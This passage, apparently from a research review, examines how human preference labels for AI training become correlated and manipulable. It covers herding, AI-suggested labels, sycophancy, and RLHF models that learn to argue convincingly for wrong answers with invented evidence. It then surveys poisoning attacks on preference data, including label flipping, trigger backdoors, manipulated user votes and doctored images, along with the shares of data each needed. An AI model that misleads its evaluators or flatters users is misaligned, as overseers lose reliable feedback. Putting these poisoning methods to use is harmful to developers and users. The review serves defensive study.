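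This is weaker support for having a leader than it may seem. Almaatouq and colleagues assume that any exchange makes people's influence less equal than in a simple average, so some of their "centralised" groups had no designated centre. A median would also protect the result from wild guesses, without giving anybody extra influence.

### Judging in sequence

Preference labels are choices between two options, so experiments that use questions with two possible answers are more relevant to them. *Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd in Sequential Decision-Making* (Frey and van de Rijt, 2021) reports eight laboratory sessions with such questions, including which of two paintings was by Van Gogh. Some people answered in turn, seeing earlier answers, and others answered independently. On the 25 questions that most people got right alone, the majority was correct in 179 of 200 cases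 when people answered independently, but in only 160 when they answered in turn.

Individual answers nevertheless became more accurate on average when people answered in turn. Yang and Grenier (2025), in *How Social Influence Shapes Collective Intelligence in Binary Choices*, use three groups of three people to explain how individuals can become more accurate while majorities become less so. Judging alone, two people in each group are right, so six of the nine individuals and all three majorities are correct. With influence, two of the groups become unanimously right, which adds two correct individuals but no correct majorities. In the third, someone who is wrong happens to speak first and wins over another member, which leaves only one person right. Seven of the nine individuals are now correct, but only two of the three majorities are.

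This is a case of herding, in which people follow earlier choices instead of their own information. Frey and van de Rijt's model describes when a group recovers from a bad start. In its simplest version, the odds that the next person answers correctly are:

odds = (odds when judging alone) × e^(s(2p − 1))

Here p is the share of earlier answers that were correct and s is the strength of social influence. If earlier answers are evenly split, the exponent is zero and they have no effect. Suppose people judging alone are right 60% of the time. With s = 2, a long sequence recovers from early mistakes and settles at about 87% correct. With s = 4, if fewer than about 40% of the answers so far are correct, each new person is less likely to be right than the earlier ones were, and the share of correct answers falls steadily until it settles at about 4%. If people judging alone are right 90% of the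 time, the sequence recovers even at s = 4.

Frey and van de Rijt saw a similar contrast in online groups of 100, which eventually corrected early mistakes on easy questions but never on difficult ones, according to the European University Institute's *When the wisdom of the crowd turns negative*. Influence could also lead a group to the right answer on questions that most people got wrong alone, if a few early answers happened to be right. In the groups of 100, correct majorities on such questions rose from 9% to 30%. This evidence is weaker, since each online participant saw only about three such questions and the groups of 15 showed no benefit.

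People sometimes herd less readily than the strongest version of the model implies. In *Social Influences in Sequential Decision Making* (Schöbel, Rieskamp and Huber, 2016), participants gave their own information more weight, relative to other people's choices, than probability theory recommends. *Studying the “Wisdom of Crowds” at Scale*, with more than 500,000 responses from nearly 2,000 people, found that influence caused herding and lowered a crowd's performance only some of the time.

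When people answer in turn, a single person can mislead everyone who follows, but if everyone first answers privately, many more people must be wrong at the start to mislead the rest. Yang and Grenier reanalysed four experiments on two-option questions, focusing on questions that 40% to 60% of people got right alone. In the three experiments where people answered in turn, groups tended to end up either mostly right or mostly wrong. Groups did not split this way in the fourth, where people answered at the same time and then revised. In that experiment, published by Becker and colleagues in 2022, exchanging answers helped groups that started out mostly right and harmed those that started out mostly wrong. Yang and Grenier's model reproduces both patterns. On questions that most people get right alone, it predicts that moderate influence makes majorities more accurate when people revise together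 and less accurate when they answer in turn.

An early vote can also have lasting effects outside the laboratory. For *Social influence bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) worked with a news site where users vote comments up or down. MIT News' *How online ratings affect your judgment* reports that they randomly manipulated the ratings of 101,281 comments over five months, giving some an artificial up-vote and others an artificial down-vote. Without random assignment, a comment might have been popular simply because it was good. An artificial up-vote made positive ratings 32% more likely and raised the final rating by 25% on average. An artificial down-vote had no comparable effect because other users corrected it.

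The size of the effect varied with the topic and with whether users were reading comments by friends or enemies. Muchnik and colleagues attribute the effect partly to changed opinions and partly to higher turnout on a site where users already tended to vote up. The experiment shows that one false vote can change a pooled rating by much more than one vote. It does not show that the crowd became less accurate, because no comment has a correct score.

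### What carries over to raters of AI output

Raters can herd only if they can see what others chose, and paid annotators who work separately cannot. In most of the InstructGPT data, only one person judged each comparison, so that person had no earlier label to follow. Visitors to Arena learn which models they compared only after voting, so they cannot easily copy the public ranking. The experiments apply more directly when annotators discuss hard cases with one another, or when a website shows how others have already rated an answer.

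In those settings, a developer can ask every rater for a private label before anyone sees another rater's label. Yang and Grenier recommend the same order for group decisions in general. The private labels also record how much raters agreed before they influenced one another.

How raters are paid may also matter when they can see each other's answers. In *Self-serving incentives impair collective decisions by increasing conformity* (2019), participants rewarded for their own accuracy moved towards the group's mean, and the group became less accurate. Rewarding them for the group's performance made their opinions more diverse and the group more accurate. Gürçay and colleagues also compared the two kinds of reward, but found that discussion improved individual estimates on 12 of the 16 questions under both.

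Many of these experiments asked for numbers, and a single extreme number can distort a mean much more than a single preference label can change a vote share. Lorenz and colleagues had to remove four "fun moves", extremely high guesses that participants entered to see how far the group's average would rise or to draw steep lines on the chart. If eleven people guess 200 and a twelfth enters a million, the mean jumps to about 83,500 while the median stays at 200. Someone who changes one of 100 preference labels shifts the result by only one percentage point. A manipulator who wants a larger effect needs extra accounts or a way to make other raters follow.

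None of the laboratory experiments tested a participant with something to gain from a wrong result. Lorenz and colleagues deliberately gave students no reward for misleading one another, and Becker and colleagues chose the central person at random. Almaatouq and colleagues' argument for centralised influence also relies on a random choice. A manipulator would seek out the central position, perhaps as a widely followed commentator or through a chatbot that many raters consult. A manipulator could also undermine the gains in decentralised networks, where groups moved towards the truth because the people who refused to change their answers were usually more accurate, by refusing to change a wrong answer.

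## Experiments on raters influenced by AI output

Raters who never see each other's answers may still all read output from the same chatbot. If the chatbot is wrong, it can mislead them all, as the mistaken opinion leader does in Boland's model. Experimenters have tested this with AI models that suggest labels, models that give advice and models that wrote the answers being rated. In the last case the influence can build up, because developers train the model further on the answers raters preferred.

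### Suggested labels

To save time, researchers and companies often have a language model propose labels and ask people to check them. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested how this changes the labels. They recruited 410 online crowdworkers and collected more than 7,000 annotations. The main experiment used 200 quotes from group discussions in New York about the pandemic and vaccination. Five people independently labelled each quote, choosing from a list of 20 labels, such as "Family & Friends" as a motive or "Did not vaccinate". A label counted if at least three of the five chose it.

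Some crowdworkers had no help, while others saw labels suggested by GPT-4 in one of three formats: a line of text below the quote, the same line with a note that the suggestions came from AI, or labels already highlighted in the form. Without help, majorities chose 40% of the labels GPT-4 had suggested. When people could see the suggestions, majorities chose 81% to 87% of them. The share that all five people chose rose from 8% to between 28% and 38%, and was highest when the labels were already highlighted. Telling people that the suggestions came from AI made little difference.

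The crowdworkers spent 66 to 79 seconds on each quote instead of 54, partly because they also had to rate the suggestions. They felt more confident, and they failed simple checks of understanding no more often than people working without help.

Researchers often use majority labels as an answer key for testing a model. Schroeder and colleagues scored GPT-4 with the F1 measure, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a model applies most of the labels in the key and few others. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the labels of people who had worked alone and 0.79 against those of people who had seen its suggestions, though its own labels were the same both times. The open model Llama 3.1 rose similarly, from 0.44 to 0.79. The suggestions also changed what the labels implied about New Yorkers. The majority labels identified only four quotes in which someone had based a vaccination decision on data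 when people worked alone, but 19 when they saw GPT-4's suggestions.

These figures do not show whether the labels got better or worse. The task is subjective, people working alone often disagreed, and a suggestion may remind someone of a label they would have overlooked. The higher agreement is not evidence of better labels, because all five people had seen the same suggestions. Asking a second model would not settle the question, because GPT-4 and Llama agreed with each other more closely, at 0.62, than either did with people working alone.

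*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested 2,784 participants on a task with right answers, checking suggested figures for carbon dioxide emissions against tables in company reports. Some participants had to supply the correct figure whenever they marked one as wrong, and this extra work made them more likely to accept wrong suggestions. Bonuses for accuracy had no consistent effect. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than people who liked automation, so a pool's accuracy also depends on who signs up for the work.

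### Advice from the same model

A shared adviser can make a group more accurate. In *Tool and Trainer?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), medical trainees at a Chinese hospital classified 30 lung scans as benign or malignant. In the first of two experiments, 84 trainees had no AI help and another 84 saw the predictions of a diagnostic system that correctly classified 25 of the 30 scans. The researchers then worked out how every possible committee of three trainees from the same group would have voted.

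| | Average individual | Majority of three | Majority of three if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 67.8% | 70.5% | 75.6% |
| AI while classifying | 75.5% | 82.6% | 84.9% |
| AI only in an earlier workshop | 71.0% | 73.3% | 79.7% |

Shared errors lowered the committees' accuracy by 5.1 percentage points without AI but only 2.3 with it. Without AI, the trainees already made many of the same mistakes, and the system corrected some of those mistakes. The trainees also rejected two-thirds of its wrong predictions, compared with less than a quarter of its correct ones. So on average, most trainees were right even about the five scans that the system got wrong, although most could have been misled on an individual scan. The researchers had warned them that the system made mistakes.

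Using AI only during a 25-minute training workshop had a less favourable effect, making individual trainees more accurate but raising the loss from shared errors to 6.4 points. Perhaps the same ten annotated examples taught everyone to look for the same features. Training does not always increase shared errors. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) analysed a large forecasting tournament and found that forecasters with the same training were wrong together no more often than those with different training. Pairs on the same team, who could see each other's forecasts, were wrong together 1.15 times as often as pairs from different teams, though forecasters may not have been assigned to teams at random.

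Other experiments found people much less willing to reject bad advice. According to AI Productivity's *UPenn Study*, Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave gave 359 people reasoning and knowledge questions with optional access to ChatGPT, and more than half consulted it. They followed its advice 92.7% of the time when it was right and 79.8% of the time when it was wrong. If half of a pool consults ChatGPT on a question it gets wrong, and 80% of those people follow it, then 40% of the pool votes for the wrong answer. The majority is then right only if more than five-sixths of the remaining 60% vote for the right answer.

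AI advice can also lead people to vote when they would otherwise have abstained. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes an experiment by researchers in France and Italy. Access to AI advice lowered the share of people who answered "I don't know" from 44% to 3%. Accuracy dropped from 27% to 9%, while confidence rose from 30% to 76%. A rater who adopts the model's mistake instead of abstaining adds a vote for it, rather than leaving the decision to people who may know more.

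The effect of advice depends on how often the model is right and how readily people reject it when it is wrong. A confident tone is not always harmful. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) cites a preregistered experiment in which an AI assistant improved people's forecasts even when researchers had instructed it to be overconfident.

Having raters consult different models restores little independence if the models make the same mistakes. Spiro (*The Oracle's Fingerprint*, 2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes were known. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77. Three models with that correlation are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones, by the formula for the effective number of raters.

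Spiro also looked for signs that chatbots had influenced Metaculus's human forecasters. On 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the community's forecasts moved towards the models' answers, but movement towards the truth could explain the shift. This result is weak evidence that chatbots had no influence, because the test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it estimated, and the later forecasts began just two months after the release. The forecasters were also considerably more accurate than the models, so they had good reason to ignore the models' answers.

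In creative work, the effect of AI help depends on whether people start from their own ideas. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) reports a preregistered experiment comparing people who wrote metaphors alone, with ideas from AI, or with AI refining their own ideas. Writers given ideas from AI generally received higher individual ratings, but their metaphors were less varied as a group. Having AI refine people's own ideas preserved the variety, which gives some support to showing raters a suggestion only after they have made a first judgment.

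### Confident wording

Raters who have no suggested labels or outside advice can still be swayed by how an answer is written. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked one group of crowdworkers to mark specific errors in answers from several models, and another group to give the same answers an overall score from 1 to 5. Refusing to answer lowered the overall score most, while factual errors lowered it much less.

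The researchers then gave the models hidden instructions to write either cautiously or "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively". They checked a sample of 300 answers for each type of error themselves and compared the results with the crowdworkers' judgments. The crowdworkers missed some factual errors, and missed more when the writing was assertive. They reported more factual errors in the cautious answers than in answers written without instructions about tone, although the researchers found fewer. Inattention is an unlikely explanation, because in more than 97% of test cases the crowdworkers gave a lower score to an answer that belonged to a different question.

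Those test cases also showed that one bad impression affects other judgments. The crowdworkers marked the misplaced answers as less factual, although they were told to judge facts regardless of the question. More assertive answers also received higher overall scores, with a correlation of 0.68, but this does not show that assertiveness raised the scores, since better answers may sound more confident. The comparison with the researchers' own checks is stronger evidence, although the researchers were judging answers from their own experiment and do not call their ratings strictly unbiased.

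Raters do not always reward assertiveness. The InstructGPT raters, who had been told to value humility, seem to have favoured hedging. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that, in a test about selling products, RLHF increased both unverified claims and weasel words, which make a claim too vague to check. The style that misleads raters seems to depend on the task and the instructions.

Style probably matters most to raters who have no firm opinion. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that people often form preferences on the spot from contextual cues. In two datasets, they found that inconsistent raters erred in particular directions. For 18.6% of prompts, excluding the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on whether content was harmful.

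### Agreement with the user

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, examined whether preference labels reward flattery. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from a public Anthropic dataset and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's views. They then used a statistical model to estimate how much each feature raised an answer's chance of being preferred. Agreement with the user's views was consistently among the strongest features, but no feature changed the chance by more than about six percentage points. Truthfulness also raised an answer's chance of being preferred.

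A second test used 266 common misconceptions. The reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2, trained on both human and AI judgments, scored an answer agreeing with the misconception above a plain correction 95% of the time. This figure exaggerates how strongly the model favored agreement, because the researchers had selected the best of 4,096 attempts at each agreeing answer, while the plain corrections gave no explanation. A correction that explained why the user was wrong usually scored higher than the agreeing answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer still scored higher 45% of the time.

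Human raters also usually preferred the explained correction, but less reliably on harder misconceptions. The raters did not hold the misconceptions and had no internet access, so the test measured whether the flattering answer could convince a third party. Sharma and colleagues suggest pooling more people's preferences as one remedy. By Condorcet's reasoning, pooling helps with misconceptions where most raters prefer the correction and hurts where most prefer the flattering answer.

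Later work found a weaker and less uniform preference for agreement. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, point out that agreeing with a user is often appropriate because the user is right. They used an AI grader that first judged whether a user's claim deserved agreement, then rated how far each answer agreed with it. The grader matched human judgments about 92% of the time in validation tests. They applied it to the Anthropic dataset, votes from Chatbot Arena, and Community Alignment, a dataset with raters from five countries.

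| How much more often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one than the less agreeable one | Anthropic | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 points | +8.6 points | +1.5 points |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 points | +14.2 points | +4.1 points |
| Invalid moral or personal claims | +3.4 points | +23.4 points | −2.3 points |

Much of the preference for agreement is therefore harmless. The Chatbot Arena figure for invalid moral and personal claims is more worrying. Those voters had written the prompts themselves, so the answers agreed with their own claims, as in the concern about self-labelling that Lambert traces to Schulman. The Community Alignment raters slightly preferred answers that agreed less with such claims. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the difference depends on who the raters are, which examples they see and what the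 developer asks them to judge.

Sycophancy also has sources other than human labels. In the same work, placing a description of the user immediately before the question increased inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points across 14 models, with no rater involved. Sycophancy was still common well after Sharma and colleagues' tests. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which seven families of models agreed with a user's stated wrong belief 63.7% of the time on average.

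Flattery affects a pool of raters differently from the way a suggested label does. If a chatbot tells two users with opposite beliefs that each is right, it pushes both towards approving of the chatbot, but not towards the same factual mistake. Flattery apparently increased users' approval of the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025.

### Wrong answers that become more convincing

Training on human approval can also make a model's wrong answers harder to detect. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, compared how well people judged models' output before and after such training. One model answered questions about long passages by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. Another wrote short programs. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each argument. Ten students who knew the programming language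 had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it.

For the reading task, the researchers trained two versions, each with a different reward model. The first reward model had learned from people who judged similar arguments without a time limit, and the second from Chatbot Arena votes. They lacked enough human ratings for programming, so they rewarded a program for passing the two easiest tests in a larger set, to imitate the quick checks that students had made in a trial.

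| Task and reward | Rise in human approval | Judgments that were wrong | Wrong answers that people accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, untimed judgments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

People approved of the trained models' answers more often, although the answers were hardly more correct. The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so it compares how convincing the wrong answers were. Before training, the reading model sometimes defended one option and then endorsed the other. After training, it argued consistently for wrong answers and supported them with invented or selectively chosen evidence. The trained programming model wrote faulty programs that were harder to read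 and often passed every test the students wrote.

Wen and colleagues measured individual judgments, but the change affects majority votes even more. If every wrong answer in the first reading test were equally convincing and raters judged independently, a majority vote of 11 raters would reject a wrong answer about 73% of the time before training but only 15% afterwards. In reality, some wrong answers are more convincing than others, so a majority would still reject the less convincing ones and be even more likely to accept the more convincing ones.

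The error rate rose for 71% and 76% of evaluators in the two reading tests and for 90% in programming, so a few gullible people cannot explain the results. Evaluators also put in at least as much effort after the model's training as before. When the researchers instead rewarded a model for being correct, its answers became more accurate and its remaining errors misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem.

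The set-up limits how far these results apply to commercial chatbots. The models were small and the raters had little time. Readers had three minutes for passages that averaged about 5,000 tokens, or nearly 4,000 words, which few people can read that fast. Before the model was trained, readers were already wrong more than 40% of the time when choosing between two options. The programming reward favoured programs that passed simple tests, so the model's success at this is less surprising than the reading results. However, the reward's correlation with the students' approval was 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 correlation between one student's approval and another's.

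There appears to be no direct replication. *Machine Bullshit* offers partial support, because RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80% while increasing misleading language. But satisfaction ratings do not measure whether people became worse at recognising wrong answers.

### When good answers carry a slant

Preference labels can teach a model something undesirable even if every rater judges carefully and nobody is persuaded of anything false. Suppose a chatbot's good answers about train travel give the right departure times and also recommend a certain hotel chain, while its poor answers get the times wrong and recommend nothing. Raters care only about the times, and each picks the good answer 80% of the time. Because a label records which answer won but not why, the labels also favor the hotel recommendation in 80% of comparisons.

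Adding raters strengthens this pattern. If 11 people judge each pair independently and the developer keeps the majority's choice, the answer with the recommendation wins about 99% of the time. Pooling removes nearly all the raters' mistakes about train times, but it also makes the hotel recommendation look like an almost perfect sign of quality.

The Bradley–Terry formula shows why a reward model cannot separate the two. An 80% preference corresponds to a lead of 1.39 points, which has to equal the value of correct times plus the value of the recommendation:

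v(times) + v(hotel) = ln(0.8 / 0.2) ≈ 1.39

The raters' actual values are 1.39 and 0, but 0.69 and 0.69, or 0 and 1.39, would fit the labels equally well. More labels of the same kind would give a more precise estimate of the sum, but not of how to divide it. A training method that penalizes large values would divide it evenly. The reward model would then predict that, of two answers with equally accurate times, 67% of raters prefer the one that recommends the hotel, although the true figure is 50%. With the majority labels, the sum is about 4.4 and the prediction rises to 90%.

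Statisticians call this confounding. The two features occur together, so the developer cannot tell from the data which one caused the result. Testing the raters would not reveal the problem, because they are judging the train times well. The developer would need comparisons in which only one feature differs, such as two equally accurate answers, only one of which mentions the hotel. A large dataset may contain some of these by chance, but only a few if the model nearly always produces the two features together.

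Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, found that training on preference labels can amplify a slant that accompanies better answers, even when raters do not favour the slant. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that something similar could happen with sycophancy. If users in a dataset are mostly right, raters have good reason to prefer answers that agree with them, but the model may then learn to agree even with users who are wrong.

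## Poisoning experiments: how few manipulated labels change a model

In a poisoning experiment, researchers alter part of a preference dataset, train a model on it, and compare the result with a model trained on the original data. Because they know how many labels they changed, they can measure how much correlated error it takes to alter a model's behaviour. In published experiments, the amount needed ranges from about a hundred altered examples to a quarter of a dataset of more than 40,000. Much of the difference seems to depend on whether honest raters had labelled similar comparisons.

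### Early experiments

In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) tried to make a model with 7 billion parameters write longer answers, which cost more when a company charges by length. They flipped 5% of the labels in a public safety dataset, choosing pairs in which the label favored a much shorter answer but a reward model scored the two answers about equally. On 73% of test prompts, the model trained on these labels gave a longer answer than one trained on the original labels, and the average answer grew from 63 to 86 tokens (words or parts of words). The share of harmful answers rose only from 7.4% to 9.9%, so a routine safety test might not have exposed the manipulation.

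Other researchers added a trigger, a phrase in the user's prompt that is meant to switch the bad behaviour on. *PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) tested 21 open models with up to 14 billion parameters. One test altered 3% of the examples by adding a trigger to the prompt and rewriting the preferred answer to mention a name or topic, such as Tesla. After training, the trigger raised the rate of such mentions by 0.7 to 82 percentage points, depending on the model, averaged over four targets. Larger models were more vulnerable than smaller ones in the Qwen 2.5 family but less vulnerable in the Yi 1.5 family.

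Fu and colleagues also found that the logarithm of the mention rate f rose roughly in a straight line with the poisoned share r. For Llama 3 8B and Tesla, the fitted line was:

ln f = 143.37r − 7.41

Each additional percentage point of poisoned data therefore multiplied mentions by about four. The formula gives a mention rate of 0.06% with no poisoned data, 0.12% when 0.5% of the data is poisoned, and 4.5% when 3% is poisoned. Fu and colleagues conclude that even a minimal amount of poisoned data can change a model substantially, but this formula implies that the effect is small when the poisoned share is small.

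Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?*, reported strong effects from manipulating a much smaller share of labels. They used DPO to train three 7-billion-parameter models on 42,537 pairs of answers labelled for harmlessness. For Llama 2, they flipped the labels of 0.5% of the pairs (about 212) and added a trigger to those pairs' prompts. The model's answers to triggered prompts were then about as harmful as when they flipped a randomly chosen 4%. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of the answers at 3.4 in both cases, on a scale from 1 to 5.

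Choosing those 212 pairs required a model already trained on the clean data, and the most influential pairs for Llama 2 were almost entirely different from those for the other two models. Manipulation without a trigger was much harder. Flipping a random 50% of the labels leaves no information about which answers are harmless, and a manipulator had to flip a carefully chosen 25% to do as much harm.

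### Votes from an ordinary account

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) studies a manipulator who, like any chatbot user, can only prompt the model and vote on its answers. The manipulator cannot write the answers, but can write a prompt that makes the model produce a false statement some of the time, and then vote for that statement.

The researchers simulated such votes and mixed 200 manipulated examples with 1,800 ordinary ones from a public dataset. They then trained Zephyr, an open model with 7 billion parameters, using KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimisation), which learns from individual upvotes and downvotes instead of comparisons between responses.

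One of the false statements described an invented animal called a wag. Before this training, the model chose the false description in 5% of multiple-choice questions. Afterwards it did so in 51%, or in 65% if the manipulator's prompts had also included a question about wags. The test questions contained none of the manipulator's instructions, so other users asking similar questions would have received the same false description. The model's score on a general knowledge test barely changed.

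Multiple-choice tests make the effect look larger than it would be in ordinary conversation. When Hillel and colleagues asked what a wag was without offering choices, the model went back to its original answer, even after training on 5,000 examples, 40% of them manipulated. When half of 10,000 examples were manipulated, it gave poisoned answers only 16% of the time. False financial news also rarely appeared in open-ended answers.

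Computer code was an exception. After training with 200 manipulated examples, the model wrote one security flaw into 60% of its programs. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to strengthen something a model already does than to overturn what it has learned. If so, a dishonest user poses more risk by reinforcing a model's existing faults than by trying to teach it new facts.

The result also depends on the training method. With DPO, Hillel and colleagues report effects of 11% on the multiple-choice questions and 5% on open-ended ones. These effects are much weaker than the KTO results, although the researchers call them comparable.

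The most worrying finding is that manipulated examples had a large effect even when heavily diluted. In the test with false financial news, the model chose the false headline 34% of the time before training and 73% of the time after training on 100 manipulated examples mixed with 10,000 ordinary ones. Hillel and colleagues conclude that the number of manipulated examples matters more than their share. But the ordinary examples came from a general dataset, not from users voting on the same headlines, so the manipulator cast 1% of all votes but probably nearly all the votes on that subject. The share of votes on the subject is what matters, as the earlier example of a bloc concentrating on one topic showed. Real users would presumably cast plenty of honest votes about a major news story, but few or none about an obscure one.

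### The smallest number of flips

An attack that works with 5% of the labels might also work with fewer. In *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025), Kusaka, Saito and colleagues ask how many flips an annotator could leave out and still produce the same reward model.

Some saving is possible because different sets of flips can teach a reward model the same thing. Imagine a reward model that looks only at length. Flipping one label where the answers differ by 100 words has the same effect on it as flipping two labels where they differ by 50. A real reward model scores answers on thousands of features, but the principle is the same. Let θ list the share of raters who prefer the first answer in each pair, and let Φ be a table of the differences between the two answers on every feature. If the features are fixed, the labels affect the fitted model only through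 the product Φθ. The manipulator can therefore replace an existing attack, which changes the original labels θ₀ to θ₁, with the smallest change ζ that has the same effect:

minimise Σ|ζᵢ| subject to Φζ = Φ(θ₁ − θ₀)

Each share must be between 0 and 1. When the dataset is larger relative to the number of features, there are more ways to satisfy the equation, and the manipulator can usually save more flips.

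Kusaka and colleagues applied this to Wang and colleagues' attack, using models with up to 13 billion parameters. The attack needed 20% to 30% fewer flips on a dataset of 160,800 pairs and 8% to 13% fewer on one of 73,907. It needed just as many on a dataset of 3,820, where the models had more features than there were training pairs. Even the largest reduction left about 5,600 flipped labels. Using fewer flips on the largest dataset also weakened the attack. With the smallest model, answers became 27% longer instead of 55%. Kusaka and colleagues note that rounding can weaken an attack, because the solution may include fractional label changes and a manipulator can only flip a label or leave it alone.

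In 2026 Yang and colleagues approached the problem from the other side, by proving that some attacks need at least a certain number of flips. Their proof covers the simplified form of DPO mentioned earlier, in which a fixed set of features determines how likely each answer is. In this setting, flipping a label always shifts the training gradient, the direction in which training pushes the model, by the same amount. That amount is at most 2β, where β is a setting that controls how strongly DPO ties the model to its starting point. Let g be the combined pull of the clean data and the training penalty away from the manipulator's target. The flips have to cancel g, so:

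number of flips ≥ ‖g‖ / (2β)

For instance, if g has length 10 and β is 0.1, the manipulator needs at least 50 flips. Honest labels that conflict with the target make g longer, which raises the minimum. A developer could use this result to rule out some attacks in advance, but only for a known target.

Yang and colleagues' experiments were very small, with seven flips among 50 labels and ten among 401. In each case they flipped a random set of labels, took the resulting model as the target, and tested whether their algorithms could work out which labels to flip. When they compared two algorithms on the 50 labels, both found all seven flips, and the retrained model was about 19 times further from the clean model than from the target. This shows that a manipulator can find a small set of flips when one exists, but not that one exists for a target anyone would want, since the targets came from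 random flips.

### Adding invented comparisons

A manipulator who can add whole comparisons, including the answers, has more freedom. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) calculates how many invented comparisons would be enough to steer RLHF or DPO to a chosen target.

The Bradley–Terry formula limits what each pair can contribute. A pair in which the two answers hardly differ teaches the reward model little, and so does a pair with an obvious winner, because the model already predicts the label. If the target reward model would put the two answers x points apart, the pair's contribution is:

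x / (1 + eˣ)

This is largest, at about 0.28, when x is about 1.28, so a manipulator cannot make up for having few pairs by making them more extreme. For RLHF with single answers, it follows that the manipulator never needs more than about this many added pairs:

(λ‖w‖² + 2N‖w‖) / 0.28

Here N is the number of existing pairs, w is the vector of feature weights in the target reward model, and λ is the strength of a penalty on large weights. If w has length 1, the formula allows for more than seven invented pairs for every honest one.

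The formula gives a number of added pairs that is always enough, but far fewer may be enough. It therefore does not show that a manipulator must add more pairs as the dataset grows, which is how Yang and colleagues interpret it. Nika and colleagues also prove a minimum for DPO, but that minimum falls as the existing dataset grows, until it no longer rules out any number of added pairs. Their results do not establish that a large dataset protects a model.

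Nika and colleagues also conclude that DPO becomes harder to manipulate relative to RLHF as the target moves further from the starting model. Pathmanathan and colleagues poisoned DPO with only 0.5% of the data by selecting the most influential pairs, and they contrast this with at least 4% in earlier work on RLHF. This seems to conflict with Nika and colleagues' conclusion, but DPO also needed about 4% or 5% when the pairs were selected randomly. Selecting pairs by their difference in reward had not helped in the earlier RLHF work, so the contrast may reflect how well each selection method worked. Pathmanathan and colleagues also found that DPO became more vulnerable when they tied the model less closely to its starting point, which fits Nika and colleagues' explanation.

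### Honest labels on doctored images

A manipulator may not need to change any labels. *The Alignment Illusion* (Duan, Yao and colleagues, 2025) considers an attack on image-generating models in which the manipulator submits pairs of images for other people to compare. Each pair contains a good image and a worse one for the same prompt. The manipulator alters the good image too slightly for most people to notice, but enough to mislead the encoder, the component that turns an image into numbers for the reward model. For example, people see an ordinary portrait of a chief executive, while the encoder produces numbers similar to those for a bald chief executive. When raters choose the better portrait, they unknowingly teach the reward model to favour baldness.

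The researchers made about 2% of the training pairs this way, or roughly 900 alongside 44,900 clean ones. After DPO training on these pairs, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium drew bald chief executives 92% of the time, up from 9%. It drew strawberries in 97% of its images of fruit, up from 6%. An attempt to make it draw cats in a flat cartoon style largely failed, probably because reinforcement learning can only reward what a model sometimes produces, and this model had hardly ever drawn cats that way.

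Duan and colleagues also showed 120 of the doctored pairs to three raters each. Individual raters preferred the doctored image in 78% to 89% of pairs, and the majority preferred it in 92%. Pooling their choices made the manipulation slightly more reliable, as in the earlier example of train times and hotel recommendations. The raters correctly judged what they could see, so adding more careful raters would not have helped. When asked to look for anything suspicious, the majority flagged fewer than 1% of the doctored images.

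This attack requires detailed knowledge of the encoder. Duan and colleagues consider that realistic because many developers build their reward models on public encoders.

### The experiments compared

| Work | Manipulator | Controls | Altered | Model | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Annotator able to relabel any pair | Labels | 5% (about 16,500) | 7 billion parameters | Longer answers to 73% of prompts |
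| Fu and colleagues, name test | Supplier of data | Prompts and answers | 3% (about 4,800) | 0.5 to 14 billion | Mentions up 0.7 to 82 points with trigger |
| Pathmanathan and colleagues, trigger | Annotator able to edit prompts | Labels and prompts | 0.5% (about 212) | 7 billion | Harmfulness of 3.4 out of 5 |
| Pathmanathan and colleagues, no trigger | Annotator able to relabel any pair | Labels | 25% (about 10,600) | 7 billion | As harmful as flipping a random half |
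| Hillel and colleagues, invented animal | Ordinary user | Prompts and votes | 10% (200) | 7 billion | False choices up from 5% to 51–65% |
| Hillel and colleagues, false news | Ordinary user | Prompts and votes | 1% (100) | 7 billion | False choices up from 34% to 73% |
| Kusaka and colleagues, largest dataset | Annotator able to relabel any pair | Labels | 3.5–4% (about 5,600 to 6,400) | Up to 13 billion | Answers 27% to 127% longer |
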